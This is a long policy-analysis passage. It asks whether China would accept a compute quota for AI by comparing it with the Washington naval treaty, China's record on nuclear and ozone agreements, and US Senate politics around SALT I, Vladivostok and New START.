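A 5 to 3 ratio would change the current balance in compute much more than it changed the naval balance. The ships on the treaty's lists, nearly all already afloat, put Japan at 60% of American tonnage, so Hughes was offering to roughly freeze the existing ratio. China has about a tenth of American compute. Freezing the current ratio would hold China there, while a 5 to 3 ratio would let its compute grow sixfold. The naval case shows a rising power accepting a ratio it already roughly had, but it provides no example of a leader inviting its main rival to multiply its forces by six.

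Like Japan then, China faces a rival that can outbuild it. But it seems to have no one in power who says, as Katō Tomosaburō did, that the country can't win the race and should limit it. Chinese leaders probably expect to catch up. If domestic chip production disappointed them for several years, they might find the argument that a limit also holds back the stronger side more attractive.

Chinese planners could also make Kanji's reply, and it would be stronger than it was in 1921. A battleship took years to build, but Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's output in 2026 alone will exceed all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. If a treaty that limited only existing chips collapsed, the United States could restore a huge lead within about a year, so China would have reason to demand limits on production too. Beatty had the opposite worry, that British shipyards would decay during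 a long pause in building, and American chipmakers would raise the same objection.

The freeze on bases is the hardest condition to reproduce. A fleet loses strength with distance from its bases, so Article XIX could change how strong each fleet would be in a war without changing the ratio. Compute has no comparable weakness, because a data centre in Virginia can support an operation off China almost as well as one in Guam. The nearest equivalent would be a limit on particular uses, such as hunting submarines, but this would be harder to verify because a program running on a chip isn't visible the way a new fort on an island is.

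A compute quota would probably leave something out, as the Washington treaty left out cruisers and submarines. Those omissions made it easier for Britain and France to sign, but then gave the powers something new to compete over. Algorithms could play the same role in AI. If a quota did not restrict them, China could hope to make up for having fewer chips with better algorithms, as its laboratories have already largely done. The United States might tolerate this as long as it believed its own researchers would stay ahead.

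Xi Jinping has more control over China's armed forces than Hamaguchi had over Japan's. Xi heads the Communist Party's military commission, and no Chinese general can claim a separate right of command, so he could more easily enforce a decision to accept a smaller quota. But that decision could also be easy to reverse. Tomosaburō's bargain depended heavily on his personal authority, and it began to weaken within two years of the signing. A quota that Xi imposed on unwilling officials could weaken in the same way under a successor.

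Hughes also tied the ratio to agreements on China and the Pacific islands, which eased some of the disputes that had led the powers to build battleships. Buckley blames later negotiators for concentrating on technical ratios and neglecting those disputes. The closest counterpart today is Taiwan, which packages nearly all advanced AI chips and is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. The two governments have not settled its status, and a crisis there could destroy a compute treaty that was working well.

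Britain's example gives little reason to expect the United States to accept parity with China for now. Britain conceded parity to a country it regarded as a likely partner, when it was about to lose its lead anyway. The United States is well ahead in chips and regards China as its main rival. The British case would become more relevant if China's chip output began to approach America's, because Washington might then see parity as the best result it could still get.

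The naval treaties also show that an end date can make an unequal ratio easier to accept but harder to renew. The 1936 expiry helped Japan accept the London limits, because officers who hated them could look forward to it. It also gave those officers a deadline to organise around, and by the final talks the navy had spent six years planning to leave. A five-year compute ratio of 5 to 3 could go the same way unless the two governments agreed at the start what China's quota would be in the sixth year.

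## China's record on agreements that fixed it behind

China has never signed a treaty that held its arsenal to a fraction of a rival's, as Japan did in 1922. But since 1963 other powers have repeatedly asked it to accept limits on nuclear weapons while it was far behind them. It refused some of these agreements and joined others, and it signed one only after finishing the work that the treaty would have stopped.

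### Refusing a test ban in 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three had already tested many weapons and could go on testing underground, while China had tested none. That August the Soviet government said that China was not ready to make nuclear weapons in any quantity and that building even two or three would exhaust its economy, as NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* reported. If China had signed, it would have had to carry out even its first test underground.

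Beijing believed that the treaty was aimed at it. Its state news agency accused the United States of trying to keep China from becoming a nuclear power, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*. On 31 July the government proposed that every country destroy its nuclear weapons instead. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* lists the first steps as closing foreign bases, ending trade in nuclear weapons and know-how, creating nuclear-free zones and stopping all tests, including underground ones. The proposal would have applied the same rules to every country, although China had no nuclear weapons to destroy.

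China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), published that day, called the 1963 test ban treaty a "big fraud" meant to preserve the monopoly of the three nuclear powers. China also promised never to use nuclear weapons first and asked the other powers to promise the same.

The Indian diplomat Sinha (1964) had already concluded in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* that China's disarmament proposals were tactical, noting that China had been calling for nuclear-free zones in Asia since 1958 without offering to give up its own programme. India had lost a border war to China just over a year earlier, so its foreign ministry was hardly neutral. But Sinha also quoted Chen Yi, China's foreign minister, who told Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear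 weapons were "a mark of a first-class power". Chen also mentioned defence, but a country that wanted the bomb partly for prestige would have refused the treaty even if it had felt safe.

Two years later China turned down an American offer that included a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which China had asked for. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*, the Chinese party newspaper reported in June 1966 that an American ambassador had asked whether China would consider such a promise in connection with the test ban. The newspaper called this another fraud to draw China into the treaty and said China would not join under any circumstances.

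### Joining the upper class of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two groups. States that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all other members promise never to acquire any. China's 1964 test qualified it for the first group, along with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, but it did not join the treaty until 1992.

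When China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it had far fewer warheads than the United States. The treaty did not lock in that gap, because it sets no limit on how many weapons a recognised nuclear power may have. It barred countries such as Japan and South Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. China therefore gave up very little by joining, and it gained a legal barrier against new nuclear powers on its borders.

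China now defends the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between five nuclear powers and everyone else. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, objects to an American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines because their reactors use weapons-grade uranium. China denounced a monopoly of three nuclear powers in 1963, but it has been comfortable sharing the privilege with four others. It might therefore be attracted to a compute treaty that gave large quotas to itself and the United States and small ones to everyone else. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't rank the five powers among themselves, so it is no evidence that China would accept second place among the privileged powers.

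### Signing a test ban after the last test

Negotiations on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones, began in January 1994, and China kept testing while it negotiated. Qin (1996), in *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China*, told the UN that China had carried out a test that day and would stop testing the next day. Negotiators finished the treaty 24 days later. China signed it on 24 September, the second country to do so, after the United States, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

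China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, according to the Wikipedia article *Nuclear weapons of China*, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000. A permanent test ban would therefore fix the US advantage in tests at more than 20 to 1, a much worse ratio for China than the present one in compute. China's record in 1963 gives little reason to expect it to sign such a treaty.

The most likely explanation is that China had what it needed. Zhang (2026) finds in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the warheads China is producing today use designs it completed before it stopped testing. The ban limited what China could learn, but not how many weapons it could build with existing designs. Its force also seemed adequate at the time. According to Zhang, China built its 1980s arsenal against the Soviet Union, and stopped building weapons and producing material for them once it could strike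 back at Soviet cities.

China's commitment is also weaker than its signature suggests. Like the United States, China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and the treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries, including both of them, have ratified it. Any party could also withdraw by citing its supreme interests.

China has been more guarded about a fissile-material cut-off, a proposed treaty banning the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. The ban would not cover existing stocks, so it would favour the countries that had produced most. The 2025 white paper supports such a treaty, but only if the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiates it as part of a balanced programme of work, with every key country taking part. The Conference works by consensus, so any one member can block the treaty. China can therefore support the cut-off with little risk of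 having to comply soon, and the white paper does not commit it to stopping production in the meantime.

Zhang argues that fissile material constrains China's present build-up less than analysts often assume. This weakens the natural explanation that China is keeping its options open because it needs more plutonium. If Zhang is right, China could probably accept a cut-off in fissile material production sooner than its diplomacy implies, though perhaps not a permanent one.

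### "Come down to the Chinese level"

During his first term, Trump wanted China to join the United States and Russia in a three-way nuclear agreement. Marshall Billingslea, his arms control envoy, invited China to talks in Vienna in June 2020, and China declined the next day. In a reply quoted in the Arms Control Association's *No Progress Toward Extending New START*, Billingslea urged China to reconsider by appealing to its wish for "Great Power status".

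The United States and Russia each had about 6,000 warheads at the time, including retired ones, and China had about 300. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would join talks the next day if Washington agreed to "come down to the Chinese level", but that everyone knew this wouldn't happen. The State Department then said it welcomed China's commitment to negotiate, and a Chinese spokesman compared the Americans to a bright person playing dumb, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*.

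Fu asked the United States to give up 95% of its warheads before China would discuss its own. Applied to compute, the same condition would require the United States to cut from 100 units to 10. The Diplomat (2020) found nothing new in the offer and took it as a demand for parity.

The terms of the American proposal are less clear, because Russia's foreign minister complained that Washington had put nothing on paper. If all three countries had kept their existing numbers of weapons, China would have stayed 20 to 1 behind. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, pointed out that an agreement based on parity would instead have to authorise China to build far more weapons than it had. He also thought China had no incentive to take part.

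The choice of unit would have mattered as much as it does for compute. New START, the US-Russian treaty then in force, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 were on launchers in January 2026. Extending the same limit to China would have let it deploy about 45 times that number.

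### A larger arsenal and fewer talks

China has more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2019, when it had about 290 warheads by Zhang's estimate. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024) estimated roughly 500, and by July 2026 their estimate had risen to about 620. China has also built about 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields since 2020. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, which would require adding nearly 100 a year.

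The American total, including retired warheads, was 5,177 in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). On that measure, the ratio of American to Chinese warheads has fallen from about 20 to 1 in 2020 to a little over 8 to 1. If China had accepted a freeze in 2020, it would have about half as many warheads as it has now. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that refusing benefited China.

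Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that China and the United States began talks on reducing nuclear risks, but that China ended them in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The same dispute could disrupt a compute agreement, even if its own terms were working well.

In November 2025, China published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. In it, China says that it keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security", but gives no number. It calls on the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive" cuts that others can verify, and says the remaining nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought that nobody should have expected more openness about the arsenal itself.

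New START then expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits, but the United States did not reply. The expiry left the two largest nuclear powers with no binding limits on their strategic weapons, which made China's condition for joining talks even less likely to be met. The day after the treaty lapsed, an American official told the Conference on Disarmament that a new one should include China, RTÉ reported.

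Trump told reporters in May that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing and received a very positive response. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by October the administration was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

China's public answers that month differed slightly. On 15 October its embassy in Washington said that arms control talks with the United States were possible if Washington created the conditions, above all by respecting Beijing's key interests, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. The next day a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the demand that China join disarmament negotiations unrealistic, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported. China's state radio quoted her as saying that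 the United States should first meet its special responsibility to disarm. Both statements may be accurate, because the embassy was discussing talks between two countries and Mao was answering a question about three. China may be willing to discuss nuclear weapons with Washington alone, provided it is not asked to commit to a numerical limit.

### Later and smaller cuts under the Kigali Amendment

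China has accepted unequal limits on refrigerants. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991, after richer countries agreed to create a fund to help pay for the change.

The protocol's Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of those chemicals but warm the climate. Rich countries had to start cutting HFCs in 2019 and must reach 85% below their baseline by 2036. China did not have to stop increasing its use until 2024, and must reach 80% below its baseline by 2045. That baseline also includes an allowance on top of its use in 2020 to 2022. China accepted the amendment in 2021.

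China had a lower income per person than the rich countries, but it was already the world's largest producer of HFCs, the chemicals the treaty limited, and the unequal terms favoured it. The case shows that China can agree to numerical limits on an important industry when it gets more time, room to grow and a final target close to everyone else's. It doesn't show that China would accept a smaller compute quota than its rivals. A quota that started at 15 units and rose towards parity would have two of those three features, while a permanent 5 to 3 ratio would have only the room to grow.

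| Agreement | China's position | What it would freeze | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | No tested weapon | China's programme before its first test | Refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Far fewer warheads than the United States | Other countries' lack of weapons | Joined in 1992 |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | 45 tests to more than 1,000 | Test experience | Signed after a last test |
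| Fissile-material cut-off | Smaller stocks | Stocks of weapons material | Supports it on hard conditions |
| Three-way nuclear talks, 2020–26 | 20 to 1 behind, later 8 to 1 | Never specified | Refused |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Poorer, but the largest producer | Use of HFCs, later for China | Accepted |

### Bad faith, caution or principle

McGuire thinks that China will not accept real limits on AI while it believes it can catch up, and that it has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which persuaded American and Soviet leaders to take limits seriously.

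McGuire's first claim fits most of the cases. China refused limits in 1963 and again from 2020, when it was building quickly. It signed an agreement in 1996, when it was still far behind but had finished the designs it wanted. His account needs only a small correction to cover the 1996 signing, since China seems to have been waiting until it had enough rather than until it had caught up.

The evidence on compliance is thinner. McGuire's article lists no violations. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *Nuclear Arsenal of China*, an entry in an online military database, says a station in Kazakhstan recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 and that Washington suspects China of muffling the explosion. China denied the accusation and said Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own tests, according to CNDP India, a disarmament group. A signal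 that small does not settle the matter. If the accusation is true, China broke its own moratorium and a treaty it had signed but that was not yet in force.

A smaller dispute followed in August 2026, when the United States and other countries complained that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed standard practice for advance notice. China called the complaint politically motivated, according to People's Daily Online's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). Five weeks earlier, China had fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the ocean.

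China's record under other treaties offers evidence for both sides. China says it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member. But atmospheric measurements published in 2019 traced much of an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. This looks more like weak control over Chinese factories than a plan to deceive, but the difference might matter little to a rival trying to count China's chips.

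Dodge and Hochberg go further than McGuire in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). They argue that China wants limits on AI because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys, and because slowing the leader helps whoever is behind. Their examples of states breaking arms treaties are interwar Germany and the Soviet Union. For China, they rely mainly on its record in trade agreements.

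China refused to join three-way nuclear talks for six years, although they would have been a good opportunity for a government that liked to sign limits and then ignore them. It may have feared that inspectors would catch it, but even so, its refusal suggests that it expects limits to bind. Dodge and Hochberg's other charge has better support. The nuclear-free zones that China proposed early on would have removed American weapons from Asia while China was still building its own, and its 2026 proposal that the largest arsenals shrink first would also restrain only its rivals for now.

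Tong Zhao and Hui Zhang see China as a weaker country protecting its ability to strike back. Zhang argues that China's nuclear forces have always depended on whom its leaders see as their main adversary. In the 1980s they were satisfied with a force that could hit Soviet cities but almost nothing in the United States, which was then a near-ally. After 2011 they came to regard the United States as the main adversary, and American missile defences and precision weapons made their small force look vulnerable. Unlike simple bad faith, this account explains both China's restraint in the 1990s and its build-up since.

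To test the caution theory, Zhao has suggested that the United States and China study whether US missile defences could be built to stop North Korean missiles but not Chinese ones. If China kept building at the same speed after Washington accepted such a restriction, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Nobody has run the test. Billingslea told the Senate in 2020 that the United States would not restrict missile defence in negotiations with Russia, and in 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a much larger system. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that Golden Dome could fuel a new arms race.

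The 1966 refusal counts somewhat against the theory, because the American question related to one of China's stated fears. But a promise not to use weapons first is easy to make and easy to break, while China could check compliance with a limit on missile defences. Some American officials think that China now wants parity or the power to coerce its neighbours. Zhang considers parity out of reach, but a force first built for protection could still be used for coercion.

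Chinese officials' third explanation is that the countries with the most weapons have a duty to cut first. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fu Cong Attends Webinar on Nuclear Disarmament* (2020) reports that Fu told a UN event in August 2020 that this was the international consensus. The fairness of this is obvious, since a country with 300 weapons can't cut far before it has none. But the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives China the same duty to negotiate in good faith as the other four powers.

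China has also never said how far the others must cut, apart from Fu's demand for equality. It asked for drastic reductions in 1996 and again in 2025. The American lead fell by more than half between 2020 and 2026, mostly because China was building up its arsenal, but Mao's answer was almost the same as Fu's. A condition with no number can justify waiting indefinitely. But Washington made the principle easier to defend by letting New START lapse while asking China to accept limits.

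Waiting has also hurt China. Zhao (2020), in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, argues that China benefited for years from US-Russian limits without contributing to them. Russia complained that one of those treaties barred it from building medium-range missiles while China built them freely. After the treaty collapsed in 2019, the United States could plan to put such missiles in Asia.

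### From warheads to chips

In all the nuclear cases, China has refused limits that would stop it before it had a force it considered sufficient, and accepted limits when it had what it needed or when they mainly held back others. Bad faith, caution and principle can each explain part of this. But six cases are a small sample, and China was much poorer in three of them than it is today.

This pattern gives little reason to expect that China would accept a freeze on compute at a 10 to 1 disadvantage. No amount of compute is clearly enough, so Beijing might never reach the stage at which it signed in 1996. The nearest equivalent to that stage is probably a domestic chip industry that no foreign government could cut off. If China waits for that, it will still be behind when it becomes willing to sign, but by much less than now.

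China might accept a limit on training sooner than a limit on chips. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty stopped countries from testing new weapons but let them build as many of their existing designs as they liked. MIRI's proposed ceiling on training would work similarly, because each country could keep running the models it had. China might sign once it judged its own models good enough, and they are already only months behind American ones. Washington would have to expect China to then build far more chips to run its models, much as it filled its desert silos with weapons designed before 1996.

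A smaller compute quota could hold back China's companies every year, whereas a smaller nuclear arsenal did little to slow the country's growth in the 1980s and may even have helped its economy. The white paper says that arms control must not restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology. China could apply this principle to compute more easily than its rule about the largest arsenals, because it wants to expand its own data centres whether or not the United States cuts back.

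Nobody has offered China a nuclear treaty with an explicit right to grow to a fixed share of the American arsenal. In 2020, such a treaty might have allowed China 3 warheads for every 5 American ones, or about 3,600 in all, nearly six times as many as it has now. China's refusals are therefore much better evidence of how it would respond to a freeze than of how it would respond to a 5 to 3 ratio.

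## Whether American politics could concede parity

Unlike Xi Jinping, who faces no vote he could lose, an American president who agreed to equal compute quotas would have to get the agreement through Congress and then hope the next president kept it. The same is true of a 5 to 3 ratio, which would leave the United States ahead but take away most of its lead.

### Three routes and an easy exit

A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both.

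*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) compiles the Senate's votes on major arms control agreements since 1945. The table gives six of them.

| Agreement and year of vote | Party of the president who signed | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Democratic | 80–19 | 76% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Republican | 88–2 | 100% |
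| Intermediate-range missiles, 1988 | Republican | 93–5 | 91% |
| Complete test ban, 1999 | Democratic | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | Republican | Unanimous | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Democratic | 71–26 | 32% |

Republican senators kept voting for treaties that Republican presidents had signed, but their support for treaties signed by Democratic presidents collapsed. The treaties differed in content, so party can't explain the whole drop. Still, a Democratic president who negotiated a compute treaty should expect most Republicans to oppose it.

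The president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, either alone or with the approval of both chambers. Approval takes a simple majority in each chamber, although opponents in the Senate can usually raise the requirement there to 60 votes. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to push Democratic presidents towards executive agreements.

A president would have trouble limiting compute without Congress. Nixon could keep to a limit on missiles by not ordering more, because the government owned them. But private companies own most American AI chips, so a president would probably need Congress to pass a law to stop Google or Microsoft from installing more.

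None of these routes would bind the next president firmly. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 by 88 to 2, but George W. Bush took the United States out of it in 2002 without asking Congress. Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles the same way in 2019. A Chinese government that accepted a smaller quota in return for American restraint would have to consider whether the next president would keep the agreement.

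Being able to leave a treaty easily would only partly reassure American senators, because leaving would free the United States to build again but wouldn't remove the chips China had installed in the meantime.

### A freeze that left Moscow with more missiles

The United States once accepted a visibly lower limit on its weapons than its main rival. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) lists 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction. At sea, the United States could increase its launchers from 656 to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by scrapping older ones.

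In a memoir excerpted by the Ford Library, Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon, put the total number of missiles allowed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,360 for the Soviet Union, 38% more.

The agreement did not count bombers or warheads, and the United States led in both. It had far more long-range bombers, and Ford wrote that it had fitted almost half its missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. The Soviet Union had deployed no MIRVs, but its missiles were bigger and could carry much more weight.

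Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who favoured high defence spending and distrusted Moscow, attacked the agreement at once, saying that it froze the United States at a 4 to 1 disadvantage in missile payload. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, drafted a reply in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Kissinger argued that the Soviet advantage would have grown without an agreement, while the United States had no programme that could change the numbers within five years. The limits did not block anything that the United States had planned to build.

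The figures support him. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, and the United States had added none since 1967. At that rate, five more years without a limit would have given the Soviet Union about 2,600 land-based missiles, compared with 1,054 for the United States.

In SALT I, Nixon accepted fewer missiles than the Soviet Union to stop the Soviet lead from growing. The United States is now the side building compute faster, so an official who reasoned as Kissinger did would oppose parity, because it would require a president to give up a growing American lead.

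### Jackson's amendment and the switch to equal numbers

Jackson knew he could not defeat the agreement, so he set terms for the next one. In an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, he asked the president to seek a treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet Union's. The White House backed the amendment, and the Senate passed it by 56 to 35 on 11 September 1972.

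Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) shows that Jackson's idea of equality kept changing. In early August he wanted equal numbers for both sides in land-based and sea-based missiles. Days later he wanted equal launchers with an allowance for payload, and by September he was also counting bombers. Few senators could comfortably vote against equality, and the amendment's loose wording left Jackson free to judge whether a later treaty had achieved it.

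The amendment was only a request, but officials soon treated it as a rule. At a 1974 meeting, Kissinger described two approaches, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*. Both sides could have the same total of missiles and bombers, perhaps 2,000. Or the Soviet Union could have more missiles and bombers (2,200 to 2,000) while the United States had more missiles with MIRVs (1,350 to 1,050). Defense Secretary James Schlesinger then told Ford that unequal numbers would have little support in Congress and would violate the amendment.

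The second approach better matched the two countries' forces. The United States planned to have only 2,000 to 2,250 missiles and bombers, while the Soviet Union was heading for about 2,500. Ford asked what good a right to equal numbers would do if Congress would not pay for the weapons. Schlesinger answered that a treaty should not tie a future government to unequal numbers, and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wanted equal totals.

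At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev settled on equal totals of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev dropped his demand to count American nuclear forces based in Europe. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974), Ford described the result as "firm and equal limits" and said that an agreement had been possible only on the basis of equality. When reporters asked about payload, he admitted that the Soviet Union was ahead but said that the United States was free to build bigger missiles.

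Visible counts thus mattered more in Washington than the overall balance. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, American negotiators told Brezhnev that it would make no strategic difference whether he had 200 or 300 heavy missiles with MIRVs, but that a limit would help politically and have symbolic importance in the United States. Jackson's worry was also strategic, however. A bigger missile can eventually carry more warheads, so the Soviet advantage in payload could have grown into an advantage in warheads.

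Jackson objected even to an agreement with equal limits. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought* reports that he and other critics thought its ceiling of 2,400 was too high, and that he wanted Congress to send it back. Kissinger replied that if Congress did so, it should also vote up to $10 billion for new weapons, to give Moscow a reason to accept a lower ceiling.

Jackson's standard would allow parity in compute, because it ruled out only inferiority. But equal limits in 1974 raised the American number relative to the Soviet one, whereas equal limits on compute would lower the American number relative to its rival's. Britain conceded naval parity when it was about to lose its lead anyway, and a president whose country was pulling ahead would find the same concession much harder to defend.

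The Vladivostok ceiling also suggests where a common compute cap would be set. The two leaders set the ceiling above what the United States planned to build, and Ford then spoke of an obligation to keep American forces at that level. It's easier to agree on a high limit than to make the larger side cut. A cap of 100 units would therefore be more likely than a cap of 40, and it would let China's compute grow tenfold.

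Leaving the ratio out of the text would help only a little. Jackson's 4 to 1 payload figure was not in the Interim Agreement. He chose the measure that made the United States look weakest, and opponents of a uniform ceiling on AI training could do the same.

### The hawk's advantage and its price

Nixon could win support for concessions to Moscow partly because he had made his name as an anti-communist. Kreps and colleagues explain this with a model in which the president knows more than most senators about whether a rival can be trusted. Each politician values what the country keeps for civilian use, plus *g* times the country's share of the two rivals' combined military effort, where *g* is higher for hawks.

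Suppose both countries put 20% of their resources into their armed forces, and a treaty would cut this to 10%. The table applies the formula to a dove and a hawk, using illustrative values of *g* of 0.45 for the dove and 0.8 for the hawk.

| Outcome | Value to the dove | Value to the hawk |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.025 | 1.200 |
| Both countries comply | 1.125 | 1.300 |
| Only the United States complies | 1.050 | 1.167 |

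A hawkish president would not sign the treaty if the rival was certain to cheat, so senators can treat a hawk's signature as evidence that the treaty is safe. They can't infer this from a dove's signature, because a dove would think spending less was worth it even if the rival cheated.

A dovish president can solve this problem by getting a hawkish defence expert in the Senate to vouch for the treaty, usually in return for more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this extra cost the "ratification premium". Other senators can learn from the endorsement even though the president bargained for it, because the expert would have demanded more to support a treaty that the rival was likely to break.

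Jimmy Carter nearly managed this with SALT II, the treaty that grew out of Vladivostok. After the 1978 elections, an aide calculated that Carter needed the votes of 20 of the 24 undecided senators. Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat whom many of them trusted, asked for the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, rather than the 3% Carter had proposed. Carter announced growth of about 4% in December 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification.

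Barack Obama had to agree to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons to get New START through the Senate. Nixon had conceded much less. To win over the Joint Chiefs, he promised money for a new submarine and bomber, which Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway".

These cases can't prove the theory, since Carter also had worse luck with Soviet behaviour than Nixon did. Experiments offer some support. In surveys summarised by PoliSciData, voters trusted hawkish leaders more when they made conciliatory moves, whether or not the diplomacy succeeded. Nixon's success also had a delayed drawback, because his administration got Jackson's cooperation partly by promising equal numbers later.

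For compute, the "dove" would be a president who wanted to slow AI down whatever China did. Trump opposes strong regulation of AI, so senators would learn more from his signature on a limit than from a dove's. But some presidents in the model are so hawkish that they sign nothing, and Trump may be one of them. He is also less hawkish on chip sales than some members of his own party, which would weaken his advantage over a dove in the area a quota would cover.

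The promises a president makes to win senators' votes could also turn the rival power against the deal. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised. A senator today might ask for more missile defence or tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and China objects strongly to both.

Voters would probably put less pressure on senators than a few experts would. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the vote on New START. A majority supported the treaty, but 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% nothing at all. In the 1974 meeting, Ford cited polls in which 54% of Americans wanted to spend less on defence and 36% wanted to spend more. Schlesinger still insisted that the public would not accept unequal numbers, but he cited no poll. People may dislike paying for weapons and still object when they hear that a rival has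 more.

### Chip sales and the size of the lead

The current argument in Washington is about how large America's lead should be. Until 2022, American governments generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in important technologies, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. The Biden administration then decided to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Trump moved back towards the older policy in December 2025, when he allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. His officials argue that such sales increase American chipmakers' market share while the best hardware stays at home.

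The rule that followed in January 2026 lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. Phillips-Robins and Tan think this is too generous. They would sell China only chips that match the best it can mass-produce, and would cap the number to keep the compute ratio at 8 or 9 to 1.

John Moolenaar's floor of 10 to 1 is stricter still, so a ratio of 5 to 3 is far outside the debate. Yet if Washington extended the January rule to every new chip and China bought its full allowance, the ratio would fall towards 2 to 1, and Huawei's output would lower it further. Export policy could in principle bring the two countries close to 5 to 3 without anyone voting for it. It is unclear how soon that could happen. In April 2026 Phillips-Robins and Tan cited reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since complained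 of a lack of orders. An administration could defend such a rule as good business, but it would find a treaty that set the same ratio much harder to defend.

American chipmakers and AI labs have conflicting interests. Chipmakers gain from sales to China. Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese labs, wants tighter export controls to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that talks with China on safety would go best if the United States were far ahead. A quota would stop American labs from expanding and reduce chipmakers' sales at home. However, a 5 to 3 ratio that left the United States at 100 units would let China add 50. If Washington allowed American firms to supply those units, chipmakers might support the treaty while the labs opposed it.

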